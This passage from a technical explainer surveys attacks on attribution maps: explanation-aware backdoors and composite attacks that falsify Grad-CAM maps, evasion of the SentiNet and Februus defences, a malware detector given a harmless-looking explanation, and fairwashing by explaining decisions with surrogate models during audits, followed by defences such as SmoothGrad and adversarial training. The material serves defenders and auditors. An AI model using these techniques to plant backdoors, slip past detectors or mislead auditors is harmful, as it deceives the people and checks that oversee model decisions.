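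For clean inputs, y is the correct label and rₓ is the original model's map, so the model behaves normally. For triggered inputs, y and rₓ depend on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | Name used by Noppel and colleagues | Label y for triggered inputs | Desired map rₓ for triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Fooling | Correct class | A fixed target map, such as a square |
| Dual | Red herring | Attacker's class | A fixed target map, or the original map inverted |
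| Explanation-preserving | Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original model's map of the same input without the trigger |

In the explanation-preserving case, a model that ignores the trigger produces the map the attacker wants but not the label. An ordinary backdoor produces the attacker's label, but its map highlights the trigger. Training can make both loss terms small only by finding parameters for which the trigger controls the label without changing the map, as in the model with x and t.

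The optimisation differentiates the map, so the explanation method must be differentiable. Noppel and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus during fine-tuning and put ReLU back for the tests. Dombrowski and colleagues also replaced ReLU with softplus when they altered images.

### How well the backdoors worked on images

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network that was 91.9 per cent accurate. The trigger, a white square with a black border, covered 1.6 per cent of the image. Noppel and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which is like Grad-CAM but weights the grids by relevance propagation.

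In the prediction-preserving attack, the trigger made a square appear in the map. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 91.0 and 91.8 per cent. On triggered images it fell to about 89 per cent for the two CAM methods and to as little as 82 per cent for the plain gradient, so the predictions were not fully preserved. A single model could also respond to four different triggers, small coloured shapes in the corner of the image that each produced a matching shape in the map.

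The dual attack changed the label of at least 99.4 per cent of triggered images, whichever target map the attacker chose. A map showing a square would make an analyst suspicious, so Noppel and colleagues also tried a fixed blurry pattern that carries no information. They reasoned that an analyst would assume the explanation method had failed and set the image aside. The manipulated Grad-CAM maps matched this pattern almost perfectly. Inverting the original map worked for the two CAM methods, but not reliably for the plain gradient.

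The next table shows the explanation-preserving attack, in which the trigger changed the label to "automobile". The distances are mean squared errors from the original model's map of the clean image.

| Explanation method | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Map distance, clean images | Map distance, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 91.6% | 100% | 0.393 | 0.612 |
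| Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 99.9% | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% | 0.082 | 0.121 |

Noppel and colleagues rescaled each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing it. For the two CAM methods, the error therefore equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two maps. Unrelated maps would have an error of about 2, and an error of 0.113 means a correlation of 0.94. The fine-tuning itself accounts for more than half of the error, because the maps of clean images also changed slightly.

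The plain gradient was again the hardest to keep intact while the label changed, as Zhang and colleagues had found for input manipulation.

On a set of German traffic signs, every explanation-preserving backdoor succeeded on 100 per cent of triggered images. The attack was easier to notice there because the original network was more accurate. In the version that attacked Grad-CAM, accuracy fell from 98.4 to 97.2 per cent, so errors rose from 1.6 to 2.8 per cent of signs. An operator who knew the original error rate might ask why it had nearly doubled, but a buyer who had never seen the original model would have nothing to compare it with.

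### SentiNet and Februus

SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images, while Februus repaints that region. Noppel and colleagues tested both defences against an ordinary backdoor and against one that preserves explanations. The overlap in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well the region that SentiNet cuts out matches the trigger.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-aware backdoor |
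|---|---|---|
| SentiNet: overlap between the mask and the trigger | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| SentiNet: accuracy in telling triggered from clean inputs | 99.4% | 61.2% |
| Februus: attack success before the repair | 100% | 99.9% |
| Februus: attack success after the repair | 6.3% | 99.9% |

SentiNet fails because it cuts out the wrong region. For a triggered picture of a dog, the false map highlights the dog's head, so SentiNet pastes the head onto its clean images instead of the trigger. The pasted region then has much the same effect as one from any harmless picture.

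An accuracy of 61.2 per cent is above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a weak signal remains. But the test favoured the defender, because Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on SentiNet's two measurements using examples with and without the trigger, whereas SentiNet normally has only clean inputs to learn from. Accuracy never exceeded 65 per cent at other settings of SentiNet's threshold.

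Februus did not stop the trigger from working. It also repainted harmless parts of every picture, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.4 to 84.0 per cent.

When Noppel and colleagues trained a network to give an image with the trigger the same map as the clean image, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. It fell far more in the tests by Doan and colleagues, whose attacker did not aim for the clean image's map. The difference makes sense because the network already produces that map for the clean image, so training has to cancel only the trigger's effect on it.

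These results come from one small network and small images. Noppel and colleagues argue that small images make the attack harder, and the example maps from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it also works on larger photographs. A person might be harder to fool than SentiNet, since a map that highlights a dog's head under the label "automobile" looks odd. An automatic defence that uses only the map would miss this mismatch.

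### Malware with a harmless explanation

Noppel and colleagues also attacked Drebin, the Android malware detector whose analyst reads only the top ten features. An explanation-preserving attack would be pointless here, because listing malicious features as the reason for a "harmless" verdict may expose the attack. They instead used a dual attack, which changes the verdict to "harmless" and replaces the list with the ten features most common in harmless apps.

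The trigger was a set of rarely used web addresses. An attacker cannot alter most features of a malicious app without breaking it, but can safely insert an unused address. The detector reads the app's code without running it, so the addresses do not have to exist.

When the trigger was present, the detector classified every malicious app in the test as harmless, and on average 99.9 per cent of the top ten features were the ones the attacker had chosen. For the malicious app described earlier, the analyst saw a false list that included the permission to use the internet and the entries that let a user start the app from the home screen, which a great many apps have.

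Without the trigger, the manipulated detector shared about 88 per cent of its top ten features with the original. Its overall performance score hardly changed, but it found 81 per cent of malicious apps instead of 70 per cent. The share of its alarms that were false also rose, from 34 to 43 per cent, although this varied considerably between runs. An operator who tracked false alarms might have noticed the increase.

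An app judged harmless raises no alarm, so an analyst who checks only alarms will never see the false list, and the wrong verdict alone is enough for the attacker. The list becomes dangerous if someone checks a sample of the apps that passed, or reopens a case after phones have been infected.

All these attacks target white-box explanation methods. The backdoor version of Makrut, Hegde and colleagues' attack on LIME, moves the high scores from the trigger to the opposite corner of the image.

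### A backdoor for the label and a perturbation for the map

An explanation-aware backdoor ties both the predicted label and the attribution map to the trigger. The attacker has to choose the label during training, along with either the map or the rule that produces it, and cannot later choose a different map for a particular image.

In a brief test, Noppel and colleagues used a backdoor to control only the Grad-CAM map and perturbed each image to change the label from "dog" to "cat". The perturbation succeeded on 70.3 per cent of images without the backdoor's trigger and 68.3 per cent with it, so the two manipulations hardly interfered with each other. They saw little practical use for this combination, since an attacker who can plant such a backdoor could also use it to change the label.

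Reversing the roles is more useful. In *Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks* (2025), Noppel and Wressnegger change the label with an ordinary backdoor and falsify the map by perturbing each input. On a personal web page, Noppel describes this as a first step towards separating the attack on the explanation from the attack on the prediction.

The attack has two phases. Before training, the attacker adds poisoned copies of 1 per cent of the training images to the data, and the victim then trains the model in the normal way. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the trigger on an image and adds a faint perturbation δ to all the other pixels:

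x′ = (x ⊕ T) + δ

No pixel may change by more than 8 brightness levels, and δ is zero on the trigger itself. The attacker chooses δ to minimise

(1 − λ) · L(x′, y; θ′) + λ · ‖h(x′; θ′) − r‖²

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger trained their backdoor with the same kind of sum, but here the parameters θ′ stay fixed and the optimisation adjusts the pixels. The target map r can be different for every image.

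Noppel and Wressnegger compared the composite attack with ADV², an attack by Zhang and colleagues that changes both the label and the map by perturbing the input of an honestly trained model. They also included an ordinary backdoor with no disguise. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate followed by the distance from the target map in each cell. The distances are on a different scale from those in the earlier table.

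| Target map | Ordinary backdoor | ADV² | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square | 99.6%, 0.283 | 95.3%, 0.079 | 100%, 0.047 | 100%, 0.073 |
| A patch in the corner opposite the trigger | 99.6%, 0.148 | 99.8%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.025 |
| A clean model's map of the same image | 99.6%, 0.124 | 31.0%, 0.005 | 100%, 0.015 | 100%, 0.001 |
| A clean model's map of a random other image | 99.6%, 0.127 | 53.3%, 0.011 | not possible | 100%, 0.001 |

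The explanation-aware backdoor produced the maps closest to the target when all images shared a single artificial target, but the composite attack came closer when the targets were realistic maps, which would be the more convincing disguise. Against the plain gradient, the composite attack also succeeded on 100 per cent of images, and its maps were closer than the explanation-aware backdoor's for every target that both could attempt.

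ADV² has to use one small perturbation to control both the label and the attribution map. In the composite attack, the trigger controls the label, which leaves almost the whole perturbation available for the map. This probably explains most of the gap in success rates for the realistic targets. ADV² succeeded far more often in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but their photographs had about fifty times as many pixel values to adjust. Noppel and Wressnegger used the same settings for every image, so an attacker who tuned them for each image might do better with either attack.

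### Where the composite disguise is weakest

The attacker cannot change the trigger's pixels without risking the backdoor, which limits control over the map in the area that needs hiding. Noppel and Wressnegger tested this by dividing images into quarters and running ADV² with one quarter left unchanged. The error was higher in the unchanged quarter than in the opposite one, at 0.137 versus 0.099 for Grad-CAM and 0.199 versus 0.132 for the plain gradient.

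They also measured how much of the trigger a defender would still find in the Grad-CAM map when the attacker tried to move the high scores to the opposite corner. A pixel counts as highlighted if its score, relative to the highest score in the map, is above the threshold in the table.

| Threshold | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 39% |
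| 30% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 70% | 60% | 0% | 3% |

SentiNet, with its threshold of 15 per cent, might still cut out part of the trigger. Februus used a threshold of about 70 per cent in the tests on CIFAR-10 and would probably leave nearly all of the trigger in place. Noppel and Wressnegger did not run either defence against the composite attack, so it is unclear whether a fragment of the trigger would make SentiNet raise an alarm. An attacker who aims for a clean model's map might also leave less of the trigger visible than one who aims for the opposite corner.

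### What each attack demands and what a filter leaves

| | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access before deployment | Control of the training process, or of the finished model's weights | 1 per cent of the training data |
| Access during use | Ability to place the trigger | Ability to place the trigger and change the remaining pixels, plus white-box access to the trained model |
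| Label | Fixed during training | Fixed during training |
| Map | Fixed during training, or derived from the original map by a fixed rule | Chosen separately for each input |
| After a filter removes faint perturbations | Label and map both remain false | Label remains false, but the map is no longer disguised |

The two attacks are difficult at different stages, so neither is simply easier than the other. An explanation-aware backdoor requires a lot from its creator but almost nothing from its user, who could trigger it by putting a sticker on a road sign without knowing anything about the model. The composite attack initially needs only a small share of the training data, but the attacker later needs the finished model's parameters and digital control over each image. A supplier of training data would not necessarily have either.

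The last row of the table is inferred from how the attacks work, because Noppel and Wressnegger did not test a filter. They ran the perturbed images on poisoned models other than the ones the perturbations were made for. The trigger still worked at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but the maps were about as far from the target as those of an ordinary backdoor.

They count this as an advantage over ADV², which also relies on the perturbation to change the label and would lose both effects if a filter removed it. But the advantage may not last if the defender also runs a detector that uses the map. With the perturbation gone, Grad-CAM should highlight the trigger again, leaving SentiNet or Februus with an ordinary backdoor to handle. The same filter would not expose an explanation-aware backdoor, because its false map comes from the parameters and needs only a visible trigger, which the filter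 would probably leave in place.

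## Which attack should a given defender expect?

Attackers can use only the routes their access allows, and they have no reason to falsify a map unless someone relies on it. Noppel considers it an open question how far the laboratory attacks carry over to real systems. For now, a defender has to infer the likely attack from the attacker's access and motives.

| | Input manipulation | Parameter manipulation |
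|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control over an input, and usually a copy of the model's weights | Control over the training or the finished weights |
| Moment of attack | While the model is in use | Usually before deployment, with any trigger added during use |
| Inputs affected | Usually one per perturbation | All inputs, or all that contain the trigger |
| Cost per input | Seconds of computing time | Almost nothing once the model is ready |
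| Dependence on the explanation method | High | High, but one model can fool several methods |
| Traces left | A faint perturbation or a visible patch in the input | Changed weights, often slightly lower accuracy, and sometimes a visible trigger |
| Where to look | The input, and how the map reacts to small changes in it | The model's origin, and its maps beside those of a clean reference model |

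A clean reference model is a trusted model of the same kind. The composite attack leaves traces in both the model and the input.

### The cost of each false map

Noppel measured how long it takes to falsify Grad-CAM maps by perturbing inputs. A batch of ten images took about 90 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. At 9 seconds per image, 10,000 images would take 25 hours, and one second of video at 30 frames per second would take four and a half minutes. A faster card would shorten these times, but Noppel expects operators to notice a delay of 90 seconds.

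A trigger takes almost no effort to use, because the attacker only has to paste a fixed pattern into each image. Most of the work is in planting the backdoor beforehand. Noppel copied the entire training set, added the trigger to every copied image, and fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models for up to 100 passes through the data. The attacker also has to search for suitable training settings. In a later comparison, Noppel tried 10 settings per model for Grad-CAM and 100 for the plain gradient.

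If all this kept the same graphics card busy for a full day, perturbing images individually would be faster for an attacker with fewer than 9,600 images. Someone who wants to get a single forged photograph past a filter therefore has little reason to plant a backdoor. Noppel's examples of attackers who would benefit from a backdoor operate on a larger scale. One attacker wants false maps for everything that arrives from a certain range of internet addresses. Another builds a deepfake generator and needs every output to fool a detector and its maps.

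Reusable patches fall between these two cases. Subramanya and colleagues made one patch per class that worked on many new images without any change to the model, so attacking each new image also took little computation. But a patch is visible, whereas a perturbation made for a single image can be very faint.

### What if the attacker has a different copy of the model?

An attacker without the defender's weights can train a similar model, prepare a perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also works on the defender's model. Noppel and Wressnegger tested this in their 2025 work on composite attacks. They trained three clean and three poisoned networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, then tried perturbations made for one network on the other two of the same kind.

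The table gives the distance between the Grad-CAM map and the attacker's target map. The last column shows the distance when nobody has tried to falsify the map.

| Attack | Target map | Attacked network | Other networks | Without falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation that changes only the map | A square | 0.056 | 0.273 | 0.286 |
| ADV² | A square | 0.079 | 0.276 | 0.286 |
| Composite attack | A square | 0.073 | 0.278 | 0.283 |
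| Composite attack | A clean model's map of the same image | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.124 |

The perturbations had almost no effect on the other networks' maps. ADV²'s success rate in changing the label also fell, from 95.3 to 15.8 per cent. The real success rate was even lower, because a tenth of the images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

The composite attack's trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time, but only because Noppel and Wressnegger had poisoned all three networks with it. The trigger should have no effect on a network trained on clean data. The result shows that a data supplier can control the label without knowing the final weights, but needs those weights to control the map.

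Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a defender some protection, though it is hard to say how much. The attackers in this test optimised each perturbation for a single network and made no effort to make it work on others. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, the 2026 work on CLIP, reports perturbations that carry over to other architectures.

### What if the defender uses a different explanation method?

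A false map can also fail because the attacker prepared for a different explanation method from the one the defender uses. Noppel trained backdoored models to produce maps showing a square under one method, then computed the models' maps with two other methods. In the next table, an error near 0 means the map closely matches the square, and unrelated maps have an error of about 2.

| Method the attacker trained against | Error under the plain gradient | Error under Grad-CAM | Error under Relevance-CAM |
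|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |

The two CAM methods are closely related, and an attack on one partly fooled the other. Neither attack fooled the plain gradient. A defender who publishes the name of the explanation method helps the attacker, and a popular default is easy to guess. Noppel trained a single model to fool all three methods, but doubts that an attacker could prepare for every method a defender might choose.

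### Who reads the map?

The attacker's goal depends on what the defender looks at. Vadillo and colleagues sort attacks by whether a person sees only the input, or also the model's prediction and its explanation. If nobody sees the attribution map, the attacker can ignore it. If an automatic detector searches for unusual maps, the attacker has a reason to change the predicted label and keep the map normal. If a person reads the map beside the label, a normal map may not fit the false label, so the attacker may prefer a dual attack, which also changes the map to fit the false label.

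A defender who misjudges an attacker's goal may choose a defence that helps the attacker. For example, requiring similar inputs to have similar maps stops an attacker who wants to change the map and keep the label. But another attacker might perturb a picture of a dog until the model predicts "cat", while trying to keep the original map. The two pictures are almost identical, so a system that meets the requirement will keep the map similar without further effort from the attacker.

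Noppel points out this conflict and considers the opposite rule, under which the map must change whenever the label changes. That rule would expose the second attacker but help one who wants a wrong label and will accept any different map. A defender therefore needs to decide which goal is most likely before choosing such a rule.

### A defender who trained the model and takes inputs from the public

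When a company trains its own image filter and lets anyone upload pictures, the most likely attacker is a user who wants a banned picture to pass as harmless, and the obvious route is the input. Other people may also be able to change inputs. Noppel mentions attackers who intercept an input on its way to the model, or who tamper with sensors before sale so that the sensors add a pattern on command.

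If the filter automatically checks the map of every picture, the company should expect an explanation-preserving attack. If it computes maps only for pictures the model has flagged, the attacker only needs the model to label the picture "harmless", because the filter then never checks its map.

The attack to expect depends first on how much an outsider can learn about the model. An attacker who has the weights can compute perturbations directly, and one who doesn't can still use a query attack such as AttaXAI unless the model returns only labels.

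Many companies start from a public network and train it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public network, whose weights may still be close to those of the finished model. Noppel and Wressnegger trained all the networks in their transfer test separately from scratch, so their result offers these companies little reassurance.

The company should next check where its training data and code came from. A company that trains its own model can still end up with a backdoor, because a data supplier can poison a small share of the images, or a compromised software library can alter the training loss. An intruder can also replace the finished model.

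The data supplier is the least able of these attackers to falsify maps. If the supplier never obtains the finished weights, the company should expect an ordinary backdoor whose trigger is still visible in the map. SentiNet and Februus suit this situation.

### A defender who downloaded the model

When a defender downloads a model, the attacker may be its publisher, a firm that trained it for someone else, or an intruder who replaced the file. Any of them can change the parameters before the defender sees the model.

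The most likely attack is an explanation-aware backdoor, which is harder to notice than a model that produces false maps for every input. The model's publisher cannot know which explanation method each user will choose, but can prepare for a few popular ones.

Users of a public model also face attackers who had no part in making it, because anyone can download the weights and compute perturbations with white-box access. These users therefore have to expect the strongest form of input manipulation even if the publisher is honest. If the publisher or a supplier of the training data is dishonest, the composite attack is also possible.

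The defender should first find out where the model file came from. If the publisher provides a checksum, a short code computed from the file, the defender can recompute it and compare. A mismatch shows that the file has changed since publication, but a file from a dishonest publisher could still match. Comparing the network's structure with the standard design would expose an attack like that of Viering and colleagues, but not a backdoor hidden in the weights.

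Defenders should also examine the version of the model that will run. Users often shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Noppel cites attacks on predictions that take effect only after someone has compressed or quantised the model, and thinks similar attacks on attribution maps are easy to imagine. A user who inspects the full model and then quantises it could miss such an attack.

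### A defender who buys predictions and explanations

Some companies send their data to a provider and receive a prediction and a map for each input. The provider runs both the model and the explanation method, so it does not need to manipulate the input or the parameters to falsify a map. Noppel notes that an attacker who controls the whole system can overwrite its outputs.

A dishonest provider would probably leave the predictions alone and falsify the maps. A lender that buys credit scores can eventually check the predictions against which customers repaid their loans, but it has no such record for the maps. A provider could use false maps to hide that its model relies on a protected feature, or on a shortcut that may soon stop working. Noppel also describes providers that plant a backdoor for later use, which puts the predictions at risk too.

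The provider's other customers may also be attackers. Anyone who subscribes can submit altered images and receive their maps, which is all that AttaXAI requires. At a tenth of a cent per query, the 50,000 queries that Tamam and colleagues allowed for each attack would cost 50 dollars. That may be too much to spend on spam, but it is small next to what a fraudulent insurance claim could pay.

The buyer should first test whether the maps agree with how the predictions change when the inputs change. Suppose the map for a rejected loan application gives income a high score and the applicant's district a score of zero. The buyer can submit the same application with a different district, keeping the combination of entries realistic. If the decision changes, the map has missed the district's effect. This does not prove fraud, since a gradient map that nobody has tampered with can also miss such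 an effect, but the buyer should not rely on that map.

The buyer could also run LIME or SHAP on the service, but a dishonest provider could use Slack and colleagues' method to recognise those queries and answer them differently. The buyer would learn less from making realistic changes to a few applications, but the provider would find it harder to recognise these as tests.

### An auditor who examines a company's model

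Developers who compute maps to debug their own model have no reason to deceive themselves, but a company that supplies a map for an audit may benefit if the auditor misreads it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) discusses explanation methods in this setting in its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025). People often propose these methods for assessing AI systems against the requirements of the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act. BSI considers it questionable whether the methods are secure and reliable enough for this purpose or for protecting consumers.

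The company may not need to falsify anything. Different explanation methods often disagree, and most have settings, so a company can choose whichever honest map looks best. Consider SHAP and a model that computes a weighted sum. With a single reference person, the score of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and rᵢ is the reference person's value. In the bank example by Anders and colleagues, the original model gave gender (1 for male, −1 for female) a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Suppose a woman with an income of 12 applies.

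| Reference person | Score of gender | Score of income |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an income of 10 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| A woman with an income of 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both calculations are correct. If the bank always compares applicants with a reference person of their own gender, gender will always score zero, although it has by far the larger weight. An auditor should therefore choose the explanation method and its settings, and should do so before seeing any maps.

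A company can go further and explain a different model from the one that makes its decisions. Noppel describes how Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fairwashing* (2019). They trained a set of surrogates, models that imitate a biased model but look fairer. The company keeps making decisions with the biased model, but explains each one with the surrogate whose prediction is closest to it.

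A small example shows why having several surrogates helps. A lender approves men with an income of at least 40 and women with an income of at least 50. It prepares two surrogates that ignore gender:

- Surrogate A approves everyone with an income of at least 40.
- Surrogate B approves everyone with an income of at least 50.

The lender uses surrogate A to explain decisions about men and surrogate B to explain decisions about women. The chosen surrogate always agrees with the real decision, and every map attributes the decision to income alone. A man with an income of 45 receives a loan and a woman with the same income does not, but neither can find anything wrong with their own map because all the bias is in the choice of surrogate.

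The auditor could expose the scheme by computing the maps on the model that makes the decisions. If the lender refuses access to that model, the auditor can submit two applications with an income of 45 that differ only in gender. Comparing the lender's decisions before and after the substitution would not help, because the decisions have not changed, and inspecting the surrogates' weights would not help because neither surrogate uses gender.

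An auditor should therefore first check who computed the maps and on which model. An auditor who can only query the model should also compare some of its answers with decisions the company has already made about real people. If they differ, the company may be using a different model for the audit.

Even if the model is confirmed to be the right one, the company may have changed the parameters to hide a feature, as Dimanov and colleagues did, or shaped the probabilities to mislead LIME. Either attack would probably be prediction-preserving, because the company wants to keep its decisions and change only how they are explained. The paired applications are useful here too, since they test the decisions themselves.

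In a 2020 user study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. Their explanations summarised a model as a set of rules, so the study does not measure how often a false attribution map would deceive an auditor. Noppel calls for user studies on forged explanations and on which maps people regard as similar, since the usual distance measures may not match human judgement.

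## What protects attribution maps against manipulated inputs?

The small ripple in the model f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100 · x₂) let an attacker lower the score of x₂ from 1 to 0 without changing the output. A defender can compute the map from more than one point, or train a network with fewer ripples. For some methods, a defender can also prove a limit on how much any small change to the input could alter the map.

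### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the input:

h(x; θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂f(x + zᵢ; θ)/∂x

Here zᵢ is the noise in copy i, which usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the two-feature model, the score of x₂ averages out to

e^(−(100σ)²/2) · cos(100 · x₂)

With σ = 0.02, the first factor is 0.14, so the attacker can move the score only between −0.14 and 0.14, instead of between −1 and 1. The averaged map is also more accurate, because x₂ hardly affects the output.

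That last benefit depends on averaging the gradients with their signs. If the software averages their absolute values instead, the upward and downward slopes of the ripple no longer cancel, and x₂ scores about 0.64 wherever the input lies. An attacker can't change this score either, but it is wrong for every input.

SmoothGrad takes more computing time, because 50 copies require 50 gradient computations. It also does not rule out an adaptive attack, since the attacker can include the same averaging in the search for a false map, with the same extra computation. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) lists noise averaging among the defences that offer no guarantee against attackers more sophisticated than those their designers tested.

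### Smoothing the network

A defender can get a similar effect from one gradient computation by replacing ReLU with softplus, because both softplus and averaging over noise turn the jump in ReLU's slope into a gradual rise. Softplus's maximum curvature is β/4, so lowering β from 100 to 1 lowers it from 25 to 0.25 for each neuron. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far a gradient map can move while the output stays constant. Lowering β also lowers this limit.

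If the defender replaces ReLU with softplus only when computing maps, the maps describe a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions. At an input of 0, ReLU gives 0, but softplus gives 0.07 with β = 10 and 0.69 with β = 1, and these differences add up over many layers. A defender who wants a low β should therefore train the network with softplus from the start.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, combined softplus with a penalty on curvature during training:

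L + λ · ‖H‖²

L is the ordinary training loss, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the slope in each feature changes as any feature changes. In the two-feature model, the Hessian's only non-zero entry is −100 · sin(100 · x₂), so the penalty would flatten the ripple. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the table has about 23 billion entries. Training does not need to compute them all, because the average of ‖Hv‖² over random directions v equals ‖H‖², and a computer can find Hv without writing out H.

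Wicker and colleagues tested this combination on income and credit data. Their attacker tried to push gender into the five highest-scoring features, which would make a model look biased. On the income data, the attack worked well against networks with ordinary training and those with a simpler gradient penalty. None of the penalties, including the one on curvature, let the researchers prove that an attack was impossible.

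### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training was designed to protect predictions. The defender attacks the current model, adds the attacked images to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this throughout the training:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) that an allowed perturbation δ can cause ]

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) added a term for the attribution map to this objective. They run integrated gradients with the clean image as the reference and the attacked image as the input, so each pixel's score is its share of the change in the loss. They penalise the sum of the absolute scores. If an attack raises the loss by 2, this sum is at least 2, so the penalty discourages changes in the loss as well as changes in the gradients.

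In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) instead trained the gradient map to resemble the image. If two images are nearly identical and each map resembles its image, the maps must be nearly identical too. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring pixels were the same before and after they used the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues on integrated gradients. For Chen's method, it gives the result for the better of two versions.

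| Images | Ordinary training | Chen and colleagues | Adversarial training | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | not tested | 69.0% | 92.9% |
| House numbers | 60.4% | not tested | 39.7% | 61.4% |
| Traffic signs | 68.7% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Flowers | 38.2% | 66.3% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Adversarial training protected attribution maps better than Chen's method on both sets of images where Singh and colleagues compared the two, although only Chen's method used the maps. But adversarial training does not always protect them. On images of house numbers, it lowered the overlap by about 20 percentage points. The rank correlation over all pixels barely changed, however, from 0.57 to 0.56, so the attack may mainly have reordered pixels near the top of the ranking.

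### Nine training methods against false Grad-CAM maps

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether a defender needs to train on maps at all. They used CIFAR-10, a small network called ResNet20, and Grad-CAM. Three of their nine methods were ordinary adversarial training:

- PGD-AT trains on the attacked images alone.
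- TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked version.
- MART does much the same, but gives more weight to images whose correct class the network considers unlikely.

They extended each of these into an "explanation-aware" version, marked with an X, in which the attacks used for training can also falsify the map and the training loss also covers the maps. X-PGD-AT and X-MART penalise the distance between the attacked image's map and the original network's map of the clean image. X-TRADES instead penalises the distance between the current and original networks' maps of the clean image, and the distance between the current network's maps of the clean and attacked images. They also adapted Chen's method to Grad-CAM. The last two methods, ATEX and CRC, are meant to stabilise maps by training on specially chosen or random changes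 to the image instead of real attacks.

The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels and wanted the map to show a square. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each defended network and ran it for 500 steps. They asked seven people to judge whether example maps counted as falsified, then chose the error threshold that best matched the majority's verdicts.

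The next table shows results for the prediction-preserving attack, which leaves the label correct. The fooling rate is the share of images whose map the attacker falsified, and the last column gives the time for one pass through the training data.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 91 |
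| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 606 |
| Chen's method, adapted | 87.1% | 98.3% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 120 |

Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't use attribution maps, reduced the fooling rate to almost zero. Most of the methods built for explanations did worse. The explanation-aware versions took about six times as long, mainly because falsifying a map takes more steps than changing a label.

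X-TRADES stopped the attack as well as the ordinary methods did and kept 8 to 14 percentage points more accuracy. But it protected only the maps. When Hahnemann and colleagues ran a dual attack on the same networks, the attacker still could not produce the square, but accuracy fell to about 3 per cent. X-TRADES might suit a defender who worries only about false maps and can accept the longer training.

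For this test, Hahnemann and colleagues had trained the other explanation-aware methods on prediction-preserving attacks, and this training often failed to keep the maps stable. When they instead trained X-PGD-AT on attacks that change the label, the fooling rate of the prediction-preserving attack fell from about 100 per cent to 2 per cent or less. Chen's method improved in the same way. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why training a network to keep its label stabilised its maps more reliably than training it to keep the maps themselves.

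Under dual attacks, the undefended network misclassified every image, and its attribution maps showed the square 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary adversarial training cut this fooling rate to 0.1 per cent or less and raised accuracy under attack to between 32 and 38 per cent. The explanation-aware versions and Chen's method kept the square out of the maps almost as reliably, but their accuracy was only 26 to 30 per cent. ATEX and CRC left accuracy below 4 per cent.

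The drawbacks of this protection apply to every input, attacked or not. With the ordinary methods, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9 per cent to between 74.6 and 79.8 per cent, so the network made two and a half to three times as many mistakes. Its maps of clean images also changed. Their correlation with the original network's maps was between 0.71 and 0.78, so anyone who had set a detector's thresholds using the old maps would have to set them again.

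Hahnemann and colleagues tested one small network on small images with one explanation method, so it is uncertain how far the result extends. Repeating their whole study would take about 16,320 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. Networks trained against attacks that aim for maps highlighting the left half of the image also resisted attacks that aim for maps highlighting the right half, and vice versa, with fooling rates of 1 per cent or less. But every attack spread faint changes over the image, so these tests give no reason to expect protection against an adversarial patch.

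### Steadier maps, but not relative to the output

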